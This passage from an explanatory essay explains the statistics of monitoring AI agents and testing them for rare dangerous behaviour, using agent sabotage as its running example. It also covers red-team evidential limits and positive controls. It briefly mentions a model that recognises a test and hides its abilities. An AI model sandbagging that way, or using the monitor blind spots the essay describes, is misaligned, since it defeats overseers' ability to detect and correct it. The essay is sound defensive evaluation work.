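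Both replies are right about the mathematics, but the advice to use the AUROC when misses are very harmful does not fit rare dangerous behaviours well. It depends on harmful misses leading to a low threshold. A company that can review only 200 runs in a million has to set a high threshold, however harmful a miss would be. The part of the ROC curve that matters to it lies at false positive rates below about 0.02%, which is one five-thousandth of the curve's width. The AUPRC gives more weight to that part, but it also includes thresholds that the company will never use. Once the review limit is known, it is simpler to measure how many dangerous runs the monitor catches within that limit.

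### Sensitivity at a low false positive rate

The *partial AUROC* concentrates on the useful part of the curve by measuring only the area up to a maximum false positive rate. Richardson and colleagues propose it and use a maximum of 10% in their simulations, which would still allow almost 100,000 false alarms in the running example. Van Calster and colleagues object to the method itself because the lowest acceptable specificity depends on prevalence and sensitivity and is not based on how serious each kind of error is.

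Many AI studies report sensitivity at one fixed false positive rate, usually 1%. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this measure to test whether language models classify text better when they write out their reasoning first. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and scored each text by the probability the model gave to the label "unsafe".

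With reasoning turned on and a threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts across nine test sets but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without reasoning, the model was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the same false positive rate. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the version that caught about a third as many unsafe texts at that rate.

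The cause seems to be overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including scores for texts the model misjudged. In one case, the model's estimated probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A high threshold cannot separate such errors from correct detections.

The size of the effect varied widely. For Qwen2.5-14B, which had no special training for the task, average sensitivity on the safety tests was 30.4% with reasoning and 32.6% without. On CovidQA, which tests whether a monitor can spot answers that their source text does not support, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's sensitivity from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning raised sensitivity further, to 79.2%. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked poorly. On several safety tests, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave zero sensitivity at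 a false positive rate of 1%, perhaps because the model used too few distinct values to allow a precise threshold.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used the same measure for a different kind of monitor. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its output. Developers may have thousands of examples of good behaviour to train a probe on but only a few of misbehaviour, so the study tested probes trained with one to ten positive examples. The probes were tested on recognising spam emails and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model.

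For each task, the researchers compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on a few positives and many negatives (1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, the extra negatives raised sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 points for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 1.5 and 4.1 points. Doubling the positives with artificial spam written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but using artificial spam to multiply the positives by ten or twenty hurt performance.

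These results are encouraging for developers who have seen only a few cases of misbehaviour, but they may not apply to new kinds. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered sensitivity by 3.1 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, so success at detecting it may be little evidence of how well a probe would detect deliberate sabotage.

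A false positive rate of 1% is also high for a rare behaviour. If the Apple team's classifier performed as well on agent runs as it did on unsafe text, it would catch 14 sabotage runs when it used reasoning and 40 when it didn't, with 9,999 false alarms either way. The strict monitor's rate of 0.01% is closer to what a company could use, but much harder to measure. A test needs 1,000 harmless runs for ten to score above a threshold set at 1%, and 100,000 for the same number to score above a threshold set at 0.01%.

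Estimating sensitivity also requires enough positive cases. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) tested a detector for a rare heart condition on 6,713 recordings, but only 14 were positive, so detecting or missing a single case changed the measured sensitivity by about seven percentage points. Evaluators should also choose the threshold on separate data, because a threshold picked for doing well on the test cases will usually do worse on new ones.

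Evaluators can also fix sensitivity and report precision. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the RARE25 contest did this for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus. The contest required each entry to catch 90% of the cancerous images and measured its precision with 100 normal images for every cancerous one. Precision remained low for most of the 11 teams, although several had strong AUROCs. At that ratio and sensitivity, a detector would need a false positive rate of 0.9% for half its alarms to be correct.

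### Precision among the top alerts

Banks have the same problem with card fraud, because investigators can check only a limited number of cards each day. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures how many of the *k* highest-scoring cards are fraudulent. It tests detectors on more than 75 million transactions over three years and assumes that investigators can check 100 cards a day. It counts cards rather than transactions because an investigator who contacts a cardholder can check all the card's recent transactions at once.

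This measure cannot reach 100% when there are fewer frauds than checks. In the running example, even a perfect monitor would have a precision of 50% among its top 200 runs, because only 100 runs contain sabotage. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each day's precision by the highest value possible that day. If the strict monitor's 40 spare reviews found no more sabotage, its precision among the top 200 would be 30%, which is 60% of the maximum.

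The investigators' results are also the first labels that a bank receives, while it learns of many other frauds only when customers report them. The study found that training one classifier on the investigators' results and another on the later labels, and then combining their scores, gave better daily alerts than training a single classifier on all the labels. A later section covers the problems that arise when labels exist mainly for flagged cases.

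Precision among the top *k* suits review after the fact, when a company can wait until the end of the day and rank all the runs. It suits automatic blocking less well, because the system has to stop an action immediately, before later ones can be ranked against it. Automatic blocking needs a fixed threshold, so the number of alarms will vary from day to day.

### When is a case worth flagging?

A review limit tells a company how many runs it can read, but not how many it should. To decide that, it has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss. Suppose that a run has a probability *q* of containing sabotage, that a false alarm costs *C*, and that missing sabotage costs *L*. Flagging the run has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *q* × *L*. Flagging is therefore better when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or

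*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) > *C* ÷ *L*

The company should flag a run when the odds of sabotage are greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss, *L*. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the odds must be better than 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%. *L* should include only the harm that an alarm would prevent. If reviewers recognised half of the sabotage they read, *L* would be half as large and the required odds would double.

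Van Calster and colleagues apply this rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common threshold is 10%. This threshold implies that nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for one that a patient needs. Clinicians the researchers asked in different countries gave acceptable thresholds from 5% to 40%, so people can disagree even about a familiar medical decision. Estimates of the harm from sabotage by an AI agent would probably vary much more.

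Many classifiers use a cut-off of 0.5 by default, which is right only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. When events are rare, this cut-off can miss nearly all of them. In *The Perils of Policy by P-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) re-examined two influential statistical models of civil war. Both contained statistically significant variables, but with a cut-off of 0.5, one model caught none of the 107 outbreaks in its data and the other caught 3 of 46.

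The failure is partly due to the 50% cut-off. Most countries are at peace in most years, so even a good model will rarely give any country a 50% chance of civil war. Ward and colleagues also tried lower cut-offs, which correctly predicted more of the wars but produced more false alarms. Their main argument was that statistical significance is a poor guide to prediction, since some of the significant variables barely improved the models' predictions of which countries would have a war.

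### Why the probabilities must be right

The cost rule requires accurate probabilities. A monitor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 1% of the runs it gives a 1% chance of sabotage contain sabotage. The AUROC and AUPRC do not reveal poor calibration because they depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave both metrics unchanged, but doctors who followed the 10% threshold would then advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

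ADNEX had a milder version of this problem. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best threshold for accurate probabilities is 10%. In these data, the threshold that minimised total harm was 6%, as we would expect from a model whose probabilities are too low.

AI monitors are likely to overestimate the chance of sabotage if developers train them on sets in which half the runs contain it. A monitor calibrated on such a set might give a run a 99% chance of sabotage, or odds of 99 to 1. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or about a 1% chance. A developer can make this correction if it knows the prevalence roughly, but a tenfold error in the prevalence will change the odds by the same factor.

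### Net benefit

Doctors who want to know whether a model leads to better decisions than no model at all often calculate its *net benefit*. For *n* cases and a threshold probability *t*, it is

net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The last factor is the ratio *C* ÷ *L* from the rule above, which converts false positives to the same unit as true positives before net benefit subtracts them. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 women and wrongly flagged 164, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have scored about 0.43. The model's advantage was small, despite its AUROC of 0.91, because operating on everyone scores well when nearly half the group has malignant tumours.

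For the two monitors in the running example, it is easier to give net benefit per million runs, as the number of sabotage runs caught after subtracting the cost of false alarms:

| One miss is as bad as | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor | Flag every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | −10 | 59 | −9,899 |
| 200 false alarms | 40 | 59.5 | −4,900 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 80 | 59.9 | −900 |
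| 100,000 false alarms | 89.9 | 60.0 | 90.0 |

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero in every row. The sensitive monitor is therefore worse than no monitor when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. When a miss is as bad as 200, the sensitive monitor is worth having, but the strict one is better. Moving from the strict monitor to the sensitive one catches 30 more sabotage runs and adds 9,899 false alarms, or 330 for each extra catch, so the sensitive monitor is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 330 false alarms. Its average of 111 false alarms per catch is misleadingly low, because the last catches add far more false alarms than the first.

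In the bottom row, reading every run is slightly better than using either monitor. This may be right for a behaviour that could kill thousands of people, but a company with only a few reviewers could not read a million transcripts, even at a few minutes each. Net benefit assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which stops being true when reviewers run out of time, because an extra false alarm may then push a real case out of the queue. With a limit of 200 reviews, the company should read the 200 most suspicious runs, as long as each passes the cost rule. If many other runs also pass, the company has a good reason to hire more reviewers.

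Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the scores for positive and negative cases. Reports on rare dangerous behaviour should also include the number of cases caught within the actual review limit, because none of these measures gives it directly.

### Adding a second review

A company can catch more sabotage without giving people too many alarms to review if it checks the alarms again first, as laboratories did with HIV tests. Suppose a second automatic check is applied to the sensitive monitor's 10,089 alarms, and it also catches 90% of sabotage and flags 1% of harmless runs. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it will pass on 81 of the 90 sabotage runs and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. People would review 181 runs, within their limit of 200, and would find 81 sabotage runs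 instead of the 60 found with the strict monitor.

Shared errors would undo most of this gain. Suppose one in ten of the monitor's false alarms involves something that also always misleads the second check, such as an agent deleting files for a legitimate reason. The second check would then pass on about 1,090 false alarms along with the 81 real cases, and reviewers who examined 200 of these at random would find only about 14 sabotage runs.

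Two checks are more likely to make different errors if they use different information. For example, one could read the agent's messages while the other examines the files it changed. The company should measure the second check's false positive rate on harmless runs that the monitor has already flagged. Those runs are harder to judge than ordinary ones, so a test on ordinary runs would underestimate the rate.

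## What does a test with no failures show?

Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a safety test. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a model that complies with one harmful request in a thousand would also get this result more often than not. A clean result, in which the target behaviour never appears, is evidence only against high failure rates, because a model that misbehaved often would probably have done so at least once.

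As before, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive an operation has ruled out only death rates above about 3%.

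Solving the equation exactly gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, the standard exact limit, which for *k* failures is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 5% of the time. The two differ noticeably only in small tests. After 20 clean trials the rule of three gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%, while after 520 both give about 0.57%, or one in 174. An evaluator who wants a bound of one in a million needs about three million clean trials. (These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval, like those in the first section, has an upper limit of about 3.7 ÷ *n* after a clean result.)

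As with other confidence intervals, the 95% describes how often the method gives a bound above the true rate. It isn't the probability that this model's rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely high rates were before the test.

A model's failure rate also has to be far below the bound for the model to have a good chance of passing. To show that sabotage occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without sabotage. A model with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its rate would have to be about one in 134,000.

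If one run contains sabotage, the evaluator can still reach the same bound with about 47,400 runs in total, provided there are no more failures. But extending the test only after seeing a failure gives the model a second chance to pass, so a model that sabotages one run in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids this problem with a bound that stays valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. It bounds the chance that the next session will show a type of failure nobody has seen yet. A sabotage test with no failures can't bound that chance, because it covers only the behaviour the evaluator defined in advance.

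### How much should a clean result change our minds?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of a clean result by asking how far it should shift someone's beliefs. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.) The analysis compares two possibilities, that the model has some worrying failure rate *p* or that it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of passing at the worrying rate divided by the chance of passing at the acceptable one:

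likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

As with alarms, we multiply the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to about 44%.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates. All use 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The second column gives the chance that a model with the worrying rate produces no failures, which Kaur calls the probability of *false certification*.

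| Worrying rate | Chance of a clean result | Effect of a clean result on the odds of the worrying rate | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | divides them by 13.7 | divides them by 6.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | divides them by 1.3 | multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | divides them by 1.03 | multiplies them by 1.9 |

So the same test gives good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. For small rates, the logarithm of the ratio is about −*np*/2, so dividing the odds by a chosen factor takes about 2 × ln(factor) ÷ *p* prompts. Dividing them by ten takes 458 prompts at a rate of one in 100, 4,602 at one in 1,000 and 46,049 at one in 10,000.

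Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For evidence of safety, a test reaches this ceiling when it is as large as the budget allows and finds no failures. If that test has 100,000 prompts, even a result with no failures cannot halve the odds when the worrying rate is below about one in 72,000. Rescoring or combining the same outputs cannot raise the ceiling, though a stricter definition of failure would change the rate.

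The ceiling depends on two choices that someone could dispute. Half the worrying rate is an arbitrary standard for an acceptable model, but changing it makes little difference. Even if an acceptable model never failed at all, the number of prompts needed would only halve. The budget matters more. A developer that could run ten million independent prompts would move the boundary from one in 72,000 to one in 7.2 million. The limit also applies only to testing that waits for failures to turn up. (A later section explains how sampling likely failures more heavily, and correcting for it, can estimate smaller rates.)

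How far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it did for alarm thresholds. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a company should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. If the odds start even, the company needs 915 prompts with no failures when the worrying failure rate is one in 100, but 92,097 when it is one in 10,000. Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. The largest had 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a rate of one in 100 but far too few for one in 10,000.

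### When does one failure outweigh a clean result?

The last column of the table shows that a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only when failures are rare, although people often assume it always is. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence at a worrying rate of about one in 750, and the clean result is stronger at higher rates.

When the worrying rate is one in 100, the single failure counts in the model's favour. We would expect about five failures at that rate and between two and three at the acceptable one, so finding only one suggests the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the worrying rate is below about one in 375. At that rate, one failure is no evidence either way.

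However rare the behaviour is, one failure at most doubles the odds that the model has the worrying rate rather than half that rate, because a failure is at most twice as likely at the worrying rate. It is much stronger evidence about whether the model can produce the behaviour at all. If a procedure would wrongly report such a failure only 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, since a model that rarely shows the behaviour would probably pass anyway. Kaur warns against comparing the factors of 2 and 100, because they apply to different questions.

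### Why 520 prompts may not be 520 trials

The formulas so far assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. Like repeated attacks on one web environment, these add less information than unrelated prompts would. The usual correction is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 25 versions of each template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

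Measured correlations can be larger than this. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks, and tripling it has the same effect as losing eight-ninths of the questions.

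For a clean result, the effective sample size is only a rough guide. Kaur points out that the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, and recommends models that let the failure rate vary between prompts, such as the beta-binomial. Suppose that a safety test had the same structure as the naming study, with 120 prompts, 20 responses to each and a correlation of 0.258, and found no failures. The upper bound would depend heavily on the method:

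| How the evaluator treats the 2,400 clean responses | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.12% |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.39% |
| Effective sample size of 407 | 0.73% |
| One trial per prompt | 2.5% |

A test with no failures also gives no estimate of the correlation between responses to the same prompt, because all the outcomes are the same. The evaluator must either use an estimate from a test of a more common behaviour, which may be misleading, or count each prompt once and accept the highest upper bound on the failure rate.

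When a test shows no failures, researchers can be tempted to report whichever count gives the lowest upper bound on the failure rate. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation procedure raised no false signals on 20 components in a control test, which gave an exact upper bound of 13.9% on its false signal rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gave 0 out of 54 from the same data, with a bound of 5.4%. The study had set a limit of 20% in advance and based its conclusion on the 20 components, reporting the second result only as a description.

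### One campaign is one trial

Test messages depend on each other most when a human expert or an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, may use all 100 on an approach that could never work. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. After five such campaigns, none of which produces the dangerous behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new campaign succeeds is 45%, whereas counting the 500 messages as separate trials would give a bound of 0.6%.

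One campaign can still provide far more evidence than one prompt. Let *q₁* be the chance that a campaign produces the target behaviour in a dangerous model, and *q₀* the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Each clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − *q₁*) ÷ (1 − *q₀*). In one of Kaur's invented examples, *q₁* is 90% and *q₀* is 10%, so one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results for the same reduction if the worrying rate is one in 1,000.

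But if *q₀* were 85%, one clean campaign would divide the odds by only 1.5, and if it were also 90%, a clean result would not change the odds at all. A high attack success rate alone therefore does not show that a test is informative, because the attack might succeed just as often on safe models.

### Why a test needs a positive control

To find *q₁*, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they know has the dangerous capability or tendency. For example, they might train a model to commit sabotage and then run the same test on it. If the test never detects sabotage in that model, finding none in a new model is no evidence that the new model won't commit sabotage.

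Evaluators need to run several campaigns against the control. If nine of ten succeed, the estimate of *q₁* is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is only 61%. With *q₀* at 10%, a clean campaign against the new model might then divide the odds by as little as 2.3 instead of nine. Estimating *q₀* is harder, because it requires a model that evaluators know to be acceptable. They can use an upper bound on *q₀* instead, but this understates the evidence.

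Kaur notes that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Even a good result on the reference model may not carry over to the new model. If the new model recognises the test and hides what it can do, while the reference model does not, the measured *q₁* will be too high for the new model and the clean result will be weaker evidence than it looks.

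*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, tells evaluators to record an abstention with a reason, and never a zero, when they have too little evidence for a defensible estimate. A test with no failures and no positive control would be a good candidate for abstention.

### What does a clean test say about repeated attempts?

Some dangerous tasks have so many steps that an agent almost never completes them in a test. Evaluators may then divide the task into milestones and test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state just before it. In a published evaluation of this kind, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones.

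Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They used 97.5% confidence and counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

- If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts.
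- If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10.

In the first case, the agent has to pass all four milestones in a row. Forty clean attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as about 8.8% per milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%. In the second case, the agent needs only four successes in any positions, which is much easier.

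Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this assumption. The assumption would fail if the agent learned from its mistakes, found another route, or had some hidden ability that made all the milestones easy at once.

### Why comparing two models takes more trials

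Developers often want to say that a new model is safer than the last one, but this is harder to show than an upper bound on one model's failure rate. According to Kaur, 299 prompts with no failures are enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%. But an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that drop is 22.6%.

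The comparison takes more trials because it depends on the difference between two counts, and both vary by chance. With 3,679 prompts for each model, we would expect about 37 failures from the old model and 18 from the new one. If the rates were one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the same comparison would take about 370,000 prompts for each model. Bounding one model's failure rate at one in 10,000 would take 30,000 prompts with no failures.

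Comparing upper bounds does not show which model fails less often. If one model passes 500 prompts and another passes 5,000, their bounds are 0.6% and 0.06%, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the amount of testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can lead to incoherent decisions, and that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, a model that passes 520 prompts in each of ten categories has passed 5,200 in total, so the bound on its average failure rate is about 0.06%, but averaging the ten separate bounds would give 0.57%.

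### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that needed a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini also argued that testing alone could not establish such high reliability.

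Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to predict how failure rates would fall as programmers removed one bug after another. For one program, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected multiplying the small failure probabilities of several separately written programs, because nobody could show that the programs failed independently.

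The one exception was a system that receives an input only once a month but that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. It would need 16 days of testing instead of a million years. AI developers are closer to this case, because they can run many copies of a model in parallel and don't have to wait for real users. Their main obstacles are paying for millions of runs, making the prompts varied enough, and judging the outputs correctly.

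Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Crashes reported to the police were over 170 times as common, and therefore much easier to measure:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported crashes |
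|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The figure in the second row is so large because an estimate with a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths, whatever the rate is. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale, and recommended combining it with simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence arrived.

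### How earlier evidence changes the answer

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, objected that engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road, because they have checked its design and tested it in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the miles driven. The analysis starts with a *prior*, the probability given to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

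With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, a clean result gives almost the same bound as the rule of three. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives about 1.9 ÷ *n*. After 520 clean prompts, the two bounds are 0.57% and 0.37%. Both priors are supposed to represent a lack of knowledge, so choosing the Jeffreys prior is not a good reason to claim the lower figure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify driving fewer test miles.

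Zhao and colleagues ask engineers for one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and assume the worst about everything else. In the worst case, the car either only just meets that target or is only just worse than a human driver. The odds that it meets the target start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human driver, we need odds of 19 to 1, so clean driving has to multiply the starting odds by just 2.1. That takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers were 10% confident that the car met the target, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the car would need 476 million clean miles.

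The same calculation works for sabotage. Suppose a developer is 90% confident before testing that sabotage occurs in no more than one in a million runs, and wants to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. About 7,500 runs without sabotage would be enough, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the developer were only 10% confident of the one-in-a-million rate before testing, it would need about 52,000.

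Most of the assurance in the first case comes from the prior, so the prior needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved safe, and allowing for doubts about the records. They also put weight on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. An AI developer could cite how its earlier models behaved after passing the same checks, but a few models give a short record, and a new model may have abilities that the earlier ones lacked. In Zhao and colleagues' approach, no amount of testing without failures can support a claim stronger than the original target.

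Statisticians disagree about how cautious the prior should be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should put everything they know into a full prior and use the whole range of results, because cautious upper bounds can distort later decisions. Zhao and colleagues reply, in effect, that a full prior forces people to make assumptions they cannot justify, and that these assumptions matter a great deal when the data contain no failures. They agree that caution can backfire, since the worst-case prior for one question may be too optimistic for another. For rare AI behaviours, where the record is short, their method has the advantage that readers can see exactly which belief the result depends on and can reject it.

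Changes to the system weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles in the example, and its maker releases a new version. If the engineers were certain that the new version was no worse, it would need no further testing. If they were 99% sure, it would need 19 million more clean miles. If they were 80% sure, it would need about 170 million, more than the original car did, because the 90% confidence in the safety target applied only to the old version. A developer that retrains its model every few months would have to work out how much more testing it needs each time.

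## How should cases be sampled when failures are scarce?

A larger random sample makes a test more informative, but it takes a lot of work when someone has to read every run. In the running example, 10,000 randomly chosen runs would contain one sabotage run on average, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless runs. To estimate the underlying rate to within 20%, the company would need about 96 failures, as in the driving study, which would mean reading about 960,000 runs.

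### Sampling by outcome

Epidemiologists who study a rare disease avoid this waste with a *case-control design*. They start with people who already have the disease (the cases), add a random sample of people who don't (the controls), and compare the two groups.

Suppose the company already knows which 100 runs contained sabotage, and compares them with 400 harmless runs drawn at random. It wants to know whether sabotage is more common when the agent has administrator access:

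| | Sabotage, all runs | Harmless, all runs | Sabotage, sample | Harmless, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 60 | 99,990 | 60 | 40 |
| No administrator access | 40 | 899,910 | 40 | 360 |

The odds that an agent had access are 60 to 40 in sabotage runs and 1 to 9 in harmless ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 13.5, which is the same in the sample of 500 as in the full million. Because sabotage is so rare, it is almost exactly 13.5 times as likely when the agent has access as when it doesn't.

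The company can also use the sample to estimate a monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. If the monitor flags 90 of the cases and 4 of the controls, the estimates are 90% and 1%. But the company can't use the sample to estimate prevalence, because it chose to make 20% of the sample sabotage. The precision in the sample (90 of 94 alarms, or 96%) depends on that 20%, so it doesn't apply to real use, and the company can correct it only with a prevalence figure from another source.

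The cases and controls also have to come from the same population. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of comparing all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ from the controls in having sought medical care and found the right specialist, so the comparison mixes the causes of cancer with the causes of being diagnosed. A company would make the same mistake if it took its sabotage runs from staff trying to provoke sabotage and its harmless runs from customers. A monitor that only recognised staff accounts would then appear to be very good at detecting sabotage.

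As with Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions, the known cases may also leave out those that nobody noticed. In the extreme case, where the company knows only about the sabotage that its monitor caught, the measured sensitivity will be 100%. (Finding the rest means auditing unflagged runs, which a later section covers.)

Controls are usually easy to find, but each extra one adds less information than the last. With *c* controls per case, the variance of an estimated log odds ratio is roughly 1 + 1/*c* times what it would be with unlimited controls. The variance is therefore about double that minimum with one control per case, but only about 20% above it with five. King and Zeng advise that collecting more than two to five controls per case is seldom worthwhile.

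That advice doesn't apply to measuring a very low false positive rate, which can take 100,000 harmless runs. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, almost every randomly chosen run is harmless, so reviewers need to read only the few that the monitor flags.

### Wars and the intercept correction

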